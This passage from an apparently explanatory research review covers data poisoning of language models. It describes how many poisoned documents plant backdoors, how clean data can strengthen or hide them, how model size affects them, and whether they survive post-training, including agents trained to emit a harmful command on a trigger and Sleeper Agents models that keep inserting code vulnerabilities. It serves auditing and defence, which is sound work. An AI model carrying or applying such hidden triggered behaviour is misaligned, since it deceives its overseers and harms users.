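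This experiment differed from the gibberish one in several ways, so it is not a direct failure to replicate that result. Its documents were much shorter, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because 2,500 of them contained slightly more text in total than Souly and colleagues' 250 and still had almost no effect. The other differences are the behaviour being planted and the post-training, which the gibberish experiment left out and which may weaken a planted backdoor.

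The agent experiments also include three runs with the same type of trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents each, on training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. If the number of poisoned documents alone determined success, the results should be similar. The finished agents produced the command on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. But there was only one run per size, and three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with ten times as many poisoned documents ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Results vary too much between runs for these experiments to support or refute the claim that the number needed stays constant.

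The content of poisoned documents can matter as much as their number. The same study compared two ways of writing the poison, at the same rate of 0.1% and with the same type of trigger. The 4-billion-parameter agents produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with one style and 3.2% with the other. An auditor who wants to know how many documents it takes to plant a particular behaviour will have to test that behaviour with more than one style of document, because testing only an ineffective style would make the model look resistant.

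### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments described so far, adding clean data weakened backdoors only slightly, if at all. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made a backdoor much stronger.

Researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German. Fine-tuning the original model on these poisoned lists alone never made it answer in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, in reply to prompts with other names or none. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name, and none in German when it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same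 number of updates still had no effect, so the extra training was not the cause.

In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from text that does not display it if another copy of the same model wrote the text. But the strengthening does not depend on this effect. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 600 examples that paired the trigger name with obsolete bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other people's names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%, again only when the trigger name was present.

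Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. In the first experiment, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model has no basis for connecting German with the name in particular. Clean examples contain the same task without the name, and this contrast singles out the name. The team expressed the idea in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the model shows after the trigger is

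L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean data relates to the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small part of each example, so c is much larger than a.

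If a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the team chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match is not independent confirmation. Under the formula, clean data cannot replace poison. However large n_c becomes, L stays below 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 6% for 100. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned to answer in German.

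The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw no strengthening. Every dataset in their Llama experiment already supplied the contrast by including one refusal of a harmful request for each poisoned example, and the data they varied was ordinary instructions.

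Clean data can also keep a backdoor hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. So the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether their model learned the behaviour, and the ratio of clean to poisoned examples affected whether it limited that behaviour to requests with the trigger.

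Given both results, a sensitivity test has to include realistic clean data alongside the suspicious examples. An auditor who trains a model on the suspicious examples alone might see no effect and wrongly conclude that they are harmless. The auditor might also see a behaviour appear without a trigger, when training on the full dataset would have hidden it behind one.

### Why the count might stay nearly constant

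Part of the reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the greater amount of clean text they train on. The larger models in the gibberish experiment did begin to respond after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. But if this were the whole explanation, adding clean text without enlarging the model should have weakened the backdoor. The backdoor did not weaken noticeably in the 600-million-parameter models, where the amount of clean text varied fourfold, or in the fine-tuned Llama model, where it varied a hundredfold.

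Souly and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the number of separate training updates containing poison also matters. They base this on runs with the Pythia model in which they poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch and inserted such batches at every update, every second update or every fifth. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, but the frequency of these batches made little difference.

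Planting a backdoor doesn't require a fixed number of updates, though. In the test with fully poisoned batches, four updates were enough. Each batch contained 1,024 examples, so the model had processed about 4,100 poisoned examples. In the gibberish experiment, the larger models began to learn after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, nearly all in separate batches. The behaviours and models differ, but the comparison suggests that a model can learn a backdoor in a few updates if each contains many poisoned examples, although it then needs many more examples in total.

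Clean text may also rarely contradict the backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary documents, they contain no examples of normal behaviour after it, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. This would explain why adding clean data has so little effect. It would also predict that a backdoor triggered by a common word needs more poisoned documents as the clean data grows, but none of these experiments tested that.

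### Are larger models easier to poison?

The 72-model experiment varied model size and the amount of data together. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers have to keep both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data fixed.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained politically biased answers, and the third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. The team scored each model's unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted its score from before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of model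 size.

Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour in all three cases. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the insecure code (p = 0.129). Only the insecure code had a trigger, so the study's strongest evidence is about poisoning in general rather than backdoors.

One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. When the team excluded it, the result for insecure code also became significant after every pass except the first. This evidence is weaker because they already knew Gemma 2 was the exception. They suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, or that their safety training may be easier to remove, but they tested neither explanation.

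Other studies point in different directions:

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, fine-tuning | 770 million and 3 billion | The larger model made more than twice as many of the intended errors |
| Zhang and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 7 billion | Larger models leaked more of their prompts; no clear pattern for the other behaviours |
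| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and 92.7% with the more effective trigger |

The agent models in the last row all trained on 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, and the team averaged three runs at each size. Their results are therefore the clearest evidence that size can help a model learn a triggered behaviour, though only up to 4 billion parameters. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that fine-tunes models to mention a chosen entity when they do a particular task, found models from 2 to 32 billion parameters consistently vulnerable, with no consistent relation to size. Larger models are often easier to poison, but not in every family or for every behaviour, and there is little sign outside Gemma 2 that size protects a model.

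It is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough for a much larger pretraining run. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used about 23 times as much text as the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment, and 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of that text. The agent study, the largest of these 2026 tests to pretrain models from scratch, used models with up to 4 billion parameters.

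Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and measure them after the last stage of training. The later results suggest varying the number of poisoned documents rather than the rate. Planting backdoors this way would provide full-scale measurements without a separate run, but the production model would contain known backdoors, and the developer would have to be confident that they were harmless before releasing it.

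## Does a planted backdoor survive the rest of training?

A planted backdoor sometimes survives the rest of training. In different experiments, clean post-training has removed a backdoor, left it almost intact, or brought out one that was barely visible. The result depends on the planted behaviour and the later training data, and model size seems to matter too. Researchers cannot yet predict the result well enough for an auditor to skip measuring it.

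### The first tests of persistence

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have hidden behaviours, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, and then gave them ordinary safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models with a hidden chain of thought (written reasoning that users do not see).

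The poison in that experiment came after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would have access at that point, so they put their poison in the pretraining data instead. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safe answers, followed by preference training on the same datasets. They called a behaviour persistent if the finished models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones.

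With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, three of the four planted behaviours survived the rest of training. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not persist, since a safety classifier found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. But its trigger still had an effect that an auditor counting only harmful answers would have missed. The poisoned models often produced incoherent output after the trigger, and the clean models did not.

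Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the data for a full run, were too weak to answer harmful requests coherently. A stronger model might therefore keep the backdoor that theirs lost. Their post-training also had no reinforcement learning, so it was shorter than the post-training used for current agents.

### Agents with poison only in the pretraining data

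The command-line agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) did go through reinforcement learning. They used the Qwen3 architecture, and poison made up at most 0.1% of their 100 billion pretraining tokens. The later stages used clean data, starting with about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, many of them about using a command line, followed by 9,369 preference comparisons and then 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

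The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it in something the agent reads. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths, which a user's own request might contain. The table gives the success rates for the more effective style of poison at a 0.1% poison rate, averaged over three runs. The rates in all columns except the last allow 32 attempts per prompt.

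| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished agent | Finished agent, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
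| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible in every row. The team's explanation is that a base model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, and the model can then act on what it learned from the poisoned data.

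Individual runs also differed widely after pretraining, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary-path trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter base models produced the harmful command on 1.3%, about 4% and 85% of prompts. After post-training, all three did so on between 88% and 97% of prompts, so the differences in risk measured on the base models had almost disappeared.

The ordinary-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest models produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from those documents. The models had learned a general pattern, so removing the known paths from users' requests would not have disabled the backdoor.

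Preference training barely changed the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly in five of the six rows. This is weak evidence that backdoors survive those two stages in general, because both stages were small. The batch sizes and numbers of passes imply about 11,000 updates for supervised fine-tuning, 220 for preference training and 60 for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 used over twenty times as many preference comparisons. The pipeline also lacked the intermediate stage of training on selected, high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining, and the team does not know how that stage would affect the poison.

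### How 32 attempts raise the figure

A deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times, and an attacker needs it to work only once, so the team counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The single-attempt rate better reflects what happens in a single encounter.

Allowing 32 attempts instead of one raises low success rates by a much larger factor than high ones. With the ordinary-path trigger, the rate for the 0.6-billion-parameter agents rises almost nineteenfold, from 0.7% to 13.1%. The rate for the 4-billion-parameter agents less than doubles, from 50.9% to 92.7%, because it cannot exceed 100%. The 32-attempt figures therefore understate how much more susceptible the larger agents were. From the smallest to the largest size, success with this trigger rises about sevenfold when agents get 32 attempts and about seventyfold when they get one.

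Allowing more attempts also narrows the relative gap between triggers. At 4 billion parameters, the ordinary path was 28 times as effective as the rare string with one attempt and about nine times as effective with 32.

Even the strongest backdoor failed in all 32 attempts on 7.3% of prompts. As with the rare string, it mostly worked on certain prompts and in certain training runs.

The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 poisoned documents (a poison rate of 0.0005%) comes from a single run with the rare-string trigger, so it should not be compared with the 92.7% for ordinary paths. The team compared it with a run that used the same trigger at a 0.1% poison rate and reached 20.0%. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 200 cut the 32-attempt success rate by a factor of about 14 and the single-attempt rate by a factor of about 57, from 3.96% to 0.07%.

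That 0.07% is about 22 harmful commands in 32,000 attempts, spread over 14 of the 1,000 prompts. The same agent produced none when the trigger was absent, and the unpoisoned agent also produced none, so the backdoor had probably survived in that model. But a test with one attempt on each of 100 prompts would almost certainly have missed it.

### Planted preferences that fade in larger models

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many planted comments reach a training set and also reports a training experiment with a different pattern. The team planted a preference for one of two competing companies or products that needed no trigger. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data.

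The researchers wrote 60 short questions and answers for each of three pairs of competitors, using 40 for the poison and the other 20 for testing. The test presents two versions of an answer, identical except that the competitors' names are swapped, and records which version the model assigns a higher probability. Unpoisoned models chose the version that favoured the attacker's side 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models chose that version than unpoisoned models of the same size.

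| Parameters | 0.1% poison: base model | Fine-tuned | Share retained | 0.001% poison: base model | Fine-tuned | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

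At the higher poison rate, the base models had all learned the preference to about the same degree, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The share retained fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. The declines were similar when the poison was written in two other text formats. A smaller dose cannot explain this, because the poison was a fixed share of a dataset that grew with model size, so the largest models processed 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

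The trend is less clear at the lower poison rate. The retained share also drops there, but mainly because the larger base models had a stronger preference before fine-tuning. The effect remaining after fine-tuning was between 1.5 and 4.2 points at every size, with no steady decline. With only 20 test questions per pair, the smallest of these effects are too uncertain to compare.

### Why the two trends with size might differ

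Taken at face value, the experiments with agents suggest that larger models retain the effects of poisoning better, and the experiments with planted preferences suggest the opposite. The experiments differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but some explanations for the conflicting results fit the evidence better than others.

One possible explanation is the kind of behaviour planted. A backdoor depends on a trigger that may never occur in the clean fine-tuning data, in which case nothing in that data contradicts it. But any conversation that compares products could weaken a general preference. This may explain why preferences fade, but not why they would fade more in larger models. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences between products, and theirs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to size.

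That result also counts against the measure as a full explanation, since Zhang and colleagues likewise compared the probabilities of two given answers. The rise among the agents doesn't come from counting 32 attempts either, because it is steeper on single attempts. The choice of baseline does matter. A retained share compares each finished model with its own base model, which makes sense for preferences because the base models already showed them. For the agents it would be close to meaningless, because the 4-billion-parameter agents with the rare-string trigger would have "retained" about 26 times their original backdoor.

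The two post-training recipes affected the planted behaviours differently. Fine-tuning on command-line tasks gave the agents the skill they needed to carry out the planted behaviour, while fine-tuning on chat gave the other models new examples of how to answer a question, which is what the poison had influenced. The agents' additional training stages did not cause the difference, because their success rates already rose steeply with model size after supervised fine-tuning. To test whether the fine-tuning data caused it, researchers would have to put both planted behaviours through both recipes, which neither team did.

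Differences in model size may explain much of the apparent conflict. The agents had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, while most of the decline in planted preferences happened between 65 and 709 million. Only the two largest preference models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, fall within the agents' range. Between those two, the remaining preference rose slightly at all three poison rates tested with the main text format and fell slightly with the two other formats. The planted preferences therefore show no clear decline over the sizes that the two sets of models share.

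The poison also differed in how repetitive it was. The agents' training data contained about 500,000 separately generated documents, while the preference poison repeated 40 short texts. If each text had about 50 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter models processed it roughly 26,000 times at the highest poisoning rate. It is also unknown whether such repetition produces a preference that fine-tuning can easily remove.

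Neither trend can safely be extrapolated to a commercial model. The agent results are more worrying because they come from larger models and a more complete pipeline, but the largest of those models has 4 billion parameters.

### More pretraining on clean text

A backdoor planted in the middle of pretraining must first survive until pretraining ends. Souly and colleagues measured this with the language-switch backdoor in Pythia. In one run, they took a copy of the model from near the end of pretraining, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and then completed the original schedule on clean data, about 1,000 more updates. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 100 to 1,000 updates reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate was near its lowest by then, so each clean update could change the model only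 slightly.

The backdoor also became more precise as it weakened. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected most of these errors, while the real trigger still worked on many prompts. An auditor would therefore be more likely to discover the backdoor by happening to try a similar phrase right after poisoning than later.

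Early measurements did not reliably predict later ones. Backdoors faded at different speeds in the longer runs, and one that initially faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates.

A very short run on clean data is even less informative. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmless backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its pretraining on poisoned text. They then trained it on clean text for 20 updates, and the backdoors' success rates did not change. Those updates covered about 84 million tokens, a tiny part of a real pretraining run.

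In their main experiment, when the team trained the model to ignore the trigger for German, the backdoor for French stopped working too. Training it to ignore the trigger for one fixed sentence left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. If an audit plants several backdoors in one model to save on training, the survival of one can therefore depend on what later training does to another, and the auditor can't treat them as separate tests.

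*Gaperon* (2025) also provides evidence from much longer pretraining. Its French-English models had 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted harmless language-switch triggers in their own pretraining data, roughly as Zhang and colleagues had proposed. By their figures, the triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the total. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model, over 98% in the middle one and 99% in the largest.

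A simple backdoor can survive among trillions of clean tokens, at a far larger scale than the agent experiment. Gaperon does not isolate the effect of model size, because its three models trained on different amounts of text. A backdoor that switches the output language may also survive pretraining but still disappear in fine-tuning.

### What the later training data contains

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a stand-in for safety training. They treated German answers as the bad behaviour and fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%.

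This clean data opposed the planted behaviour directly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a similar case, in which models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training on harmless answers then deactivated it. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful compliance also disappeared, which fits the same pattern.

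Backdoors in agents have proved harder to remove, perhaps because ordinary training tasks seldom give the model a reason to unlearn one unusual action. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), agents learned a backdoor from fine-tuning data that was a quarter or half poisoned. After further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% on one set of tasks and at 100% on another, even though the clean examples for the first set came from the same source as the poisoned ones.

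In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), an ordinary backdoor in programming agents partly survived further training. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of solved tasks reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%. These small increases could be chance, since each rate is based on 100 prompts. In another version of the test, however, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's rate from 51% to 70%, an increase too large to dismiss as sampling error. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks can apparently strengthen a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened.

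Training does not always remove the behaviours that its data trains against. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived training on clean data, even though every coherent answer in that data trained the model against gibberish. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training that was meant to remove bad behaviour. The amount of poison also differed widely between these experiments, and may matter as much to whether a backdoor survives as the content of the clean data.

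### What an audit misses if it covers only one stage

An audit that stops after pretraining can underestimate or overestimate a backdoor's effect in the finished model. With the ordinary-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the harmful command on 2.9% of prompts after pretraining, but on 51.9% once training was finished. With the rare string, the audit would have found almost nothing at any model size. It would have overestimated the planted preferences, because a 19-point effect in the largest base models shrank to 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

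Auditors can avoid much of this error by putting each base model through at least one round of supervised fine-tuning before testing it. In the agent experiment, success changed little after that stage, and at the largest model size the stage took less than 4% as much processor time as pretraining. The fine-tuning data should resemble the developer's own, since an agent that has never learned to type commands cannot show a backdoor that consists of typing one. If the developer uses much more reinforcement learning than the agent experiment did, the auditor will need to include some too.

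An audit that plants its backdoor only during fine-tuning takes even less compute, but it leaves out two obstacles that pretraining poison faces. The poison must survive the rest of pretraining, and what the model learned from web documents must carry over to conversations in a format that those documents did not use. The second obstacle may partly explain why one style of pretraining poison worked so much better than the other in the agents. A fine-tuning backdoor avoids this obstacle because the model learns it in the format in which it will later be used.

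A test that plants a backdoor during fine-tuning can show whether a particular round of safety training removes that backdoor. But if the backdoor disappears, the developer still has little basis for concluding that later training stages would also remove one the model learned from poisoned web data during pretraining.

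## How much does bad data change a model when no trigger is involved?

Poisoned data without a trigger changes how a model responds to ordinary inputs, so an auditor can measure the change on ordinary text and plot it against the amount of poisoned data. The slope of that curve is the model's sensitivity. Small amounts usually have little effect on a model's average quality. A few hundred documents can still plant a backdoor in such a model, but the average barely changes because the backdoor affects only a few inputs.

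### Average quality and backdoors

Suppose poisoned data raises a model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 1 on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the test text. Perplexity on that topic rises by a factor of about 2.7, but over the whole test set the loss rises by only 0.001 and perplexity by 0.1%, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise. A backdoor affects the average even less.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured behaviour with and without a trigger in 22 open models. They poisoned 3% of a set of preference comparisons so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political topic. With the trigger, the poisoned models mentioned the chosen subject 0.7 to 82 percentage points more often than matched clean models, averaged over four subjects. Without it, most of the poisoned models stayed within 2 points of the clean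 ones. But Llama 2 13B's rate of mentioning one coffee brand differed from the clean model's by 16 points without the trigger, so a test of ordinary behaviour could have exposed the poison.

The team also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama 3 8B and one company's name, they fitted the formula

ln *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41,

where *f* is the share of triggered answers that mention the company and *r* is the poison rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 4.5% at a rate of 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but by this formula a rate of 0.01% has almost no effect. The formula also can't hold everywhere. For a politician's name in the same model, the fitted version predicts a share of 189% at a rate of 3%.

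These models are old, but a newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench training procedure and poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The backdoor's success rate rose while training still improved the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark.

### Perplexity against poison rate

Halder and colleagues measured general damage instead, as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text at each poison rate ε:

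Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%.

The models have 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters and were trained on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison consisted of short conversations in which the answer was either random characters or a French translation of an English document. These conversations contained a trigger, but the curves were measured only on clean test text, so they show how the poison affected the models' ordinary predictions.

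Over the range of doses tested, the damage approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *a* and height set by *C*. The fitted *a* was not a whole number, and both constants drifted during training.

The exponent determines how much a developer gains by removing bad data. Suppose a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 5%, and a filter then cuts the rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The exponents in this table are illustrative, not measured.

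| Exponent *a* | Damage falls by a factor of | Remaining rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5% |

If the exponent is 2, the developer can stop worrying about general damage after a modest clean-up, but if it is 0.5, a tenth of the damage remains even after a very thorough clean-up.

At the end of training, both *a* and *C* were higher for larger models, but a larger model can still be harmed less at low poison rates. For example, if a small model had *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 and a large one had *C* = 5 and *a* = 1 (made-up values), the harm would be equal at a poison rate of 4%, and the large model would do worse only above that rate. The comparison by size may also be confounded, because the largest model's token budget is about twice what the team's rule for training length would give it.

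In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) also found that moderate data corruption did limited harm to average model quality. They added a data-quality term to the usual formula for predicting loss from model size and amount of data. When they injected noise into training data for translation and language modelling, the loss changed predictably.

### Why a smooth loss predicts an exponent of 2

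The argument is easiest to follow for a model with a single parameter θ. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises

(1 − ε)·L_clean(θ) + ε·L_poison(θ).

Let θ₀ be the value that minimises the clean loss. Close to its minimum, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so

L_clean(θ) ≈ L_clean(θ₀) + ½*h*(θ − θ₀)²,

where *h* is the curvature. The clean loss has zero slope at θ₀, but the poison loss generally has some other slope there, *s*, because different data favours a different parameter value.

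At the minimum of the mixture the two slopes cancel. For small ε this means *h*(θ − θ₀) + ε*s* ≈ 0, which gives

θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε*s*/*h*.

The parameter therefore moves in proportion to the poison rate. Putting this shift into the parabola gives the rise in clean loss:

½*h*(ε*s*/*h*)² = ε²*s*²/(2*h*).

Doubling the poison moves the parameter twice as far and quadruples the rise in loss. A small step from the minimum barely raises the loss because the curve is flat there. The relative rise in perplexity is the exponential of the rise in loss, minus 1, and for small rises the two are nearly equal. So Δ also grows with ε², and *a* = 2.

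Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters. Their proof assumes that the losses are analytic (smooth enough to write as a power series) and that the clean minimum curves upwards in every direction. Under these conditions only whole-number powers of ε can appear. If the clean model is not at a minimum of the test loss, for instance because training stopped early, a term proportional to ε remains and dominates at small doses, so *a* = 1.

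### What a non-integer exponent implies

If an exponent such as 0.5 or 1.3 held down to arbitrarily small doses, at least one of these conditions would have to fail. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the loss is almost flat along many directions in parameter space. The curvature *h* is small in these directions, which makes the shift ε*s*/*h* large, so a little poison can move the model a long way.

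Training takes time to do this. After a training time *T*, the model has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*T*) of the distance to the optimum along a direction with curvature λ, so it has barely moved along the flattest ones. Longer training reduces what the model has still to learn from the clean data, in proportion to *T*^(−β), but the influence of the poison grows in proportion to *T*^γ. At the training time where the two effects balance, the theory gives

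*a* = 2β/(β + γ),

which need not be a whole number.

The team measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters and found many nearly flat directions. With the simplest assumptions about the other constants, that measurement gives an exponent of about 1.13. But the balancing time gets longer as the poison rate falls, whereas a dose curve compares models trained for the same time. At a fixed training time, the team's expression for the damage is a term in ε plus a term in ε², which is a smooth function of ε.

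Over a limited range of doses, such a sum can look like a power law. If Δ = ε + 10ε², for example, raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% raises the damage from 1.1% to 20%, and a power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 1.26. The poisoned models also trained on a smaller amount of clean text than their controls, which should itself cause some damage proportional to ε. A fitted exponent between 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence of unusual structure, and the team acknowledges that small poison rates need further experiments. The team also reports exponents below 1 for smaller models late in training. These need another explanation, possibly that damage levels off as the dose rises.

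They could prove non-integer exponents only in a much simpler system, a linear regression on data with rare extreme values. In one version, the damage grows with ε^0.5 when there are few examples per parameter and with ε when there are many. The exponents differ because a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean data for a parameter when there is very little of it, so the poison rate determines how many parameters go badly wrong. When clean data is plentiful, it dilutes the poison across all the parameters. If something similar happens in language models, small doses should do the most harm on subjects that the training data rarely covers, and average perplexity would barely reflect that harm.

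### False medical content

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested false content in a single domain, medicine. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, a public training dataset. The team used GPT-3.5 to write misinformation and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with it. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

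The team then tried lower doses, using false claims about vaccines. At the lowest dose, 2,000 articles replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), which increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to the paper's figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at that dose. At ten times the dose, over 10% were wrong, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

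Clean models give wrong answers too, so the dose curve should show only the wrong answers in excess of the clean model's rate. A tenfold cut in dose reduced wrong answers from about 10% to 7%, but its effect on the excess depends heavily on that clean rate. The 4.8% rise at the lower dose could be in percentage points, which would put the clean rate at about 2%, or relative, which would put it near 6.7%. In the first case, the tenfold cut reduces the excess from about 8 points to 5, so the excess scales with dose to the power of roughly 0.2. In the second, the excess falls from about 3.3 points to 0.3, an exponent of about 1. Two rounded figures aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve.

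Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the harm depends on the poison rate, which it holds at 0.001%. For simple backdoors, however, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the rate. False claims about vaccines may behave differently, because ordinary training data contains many accurate statements that contradict them. To test this, researchers would have to fix the number of false articles and vary the amount of accurate medical text.

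The poisoned models performed about as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks that the team used. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, also reports that common benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The benchmarks probably contained few questions on which the false articles would change the models' answers. A targeted test revealed the harm, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this test as counting harmful responses to adversarial prompts.

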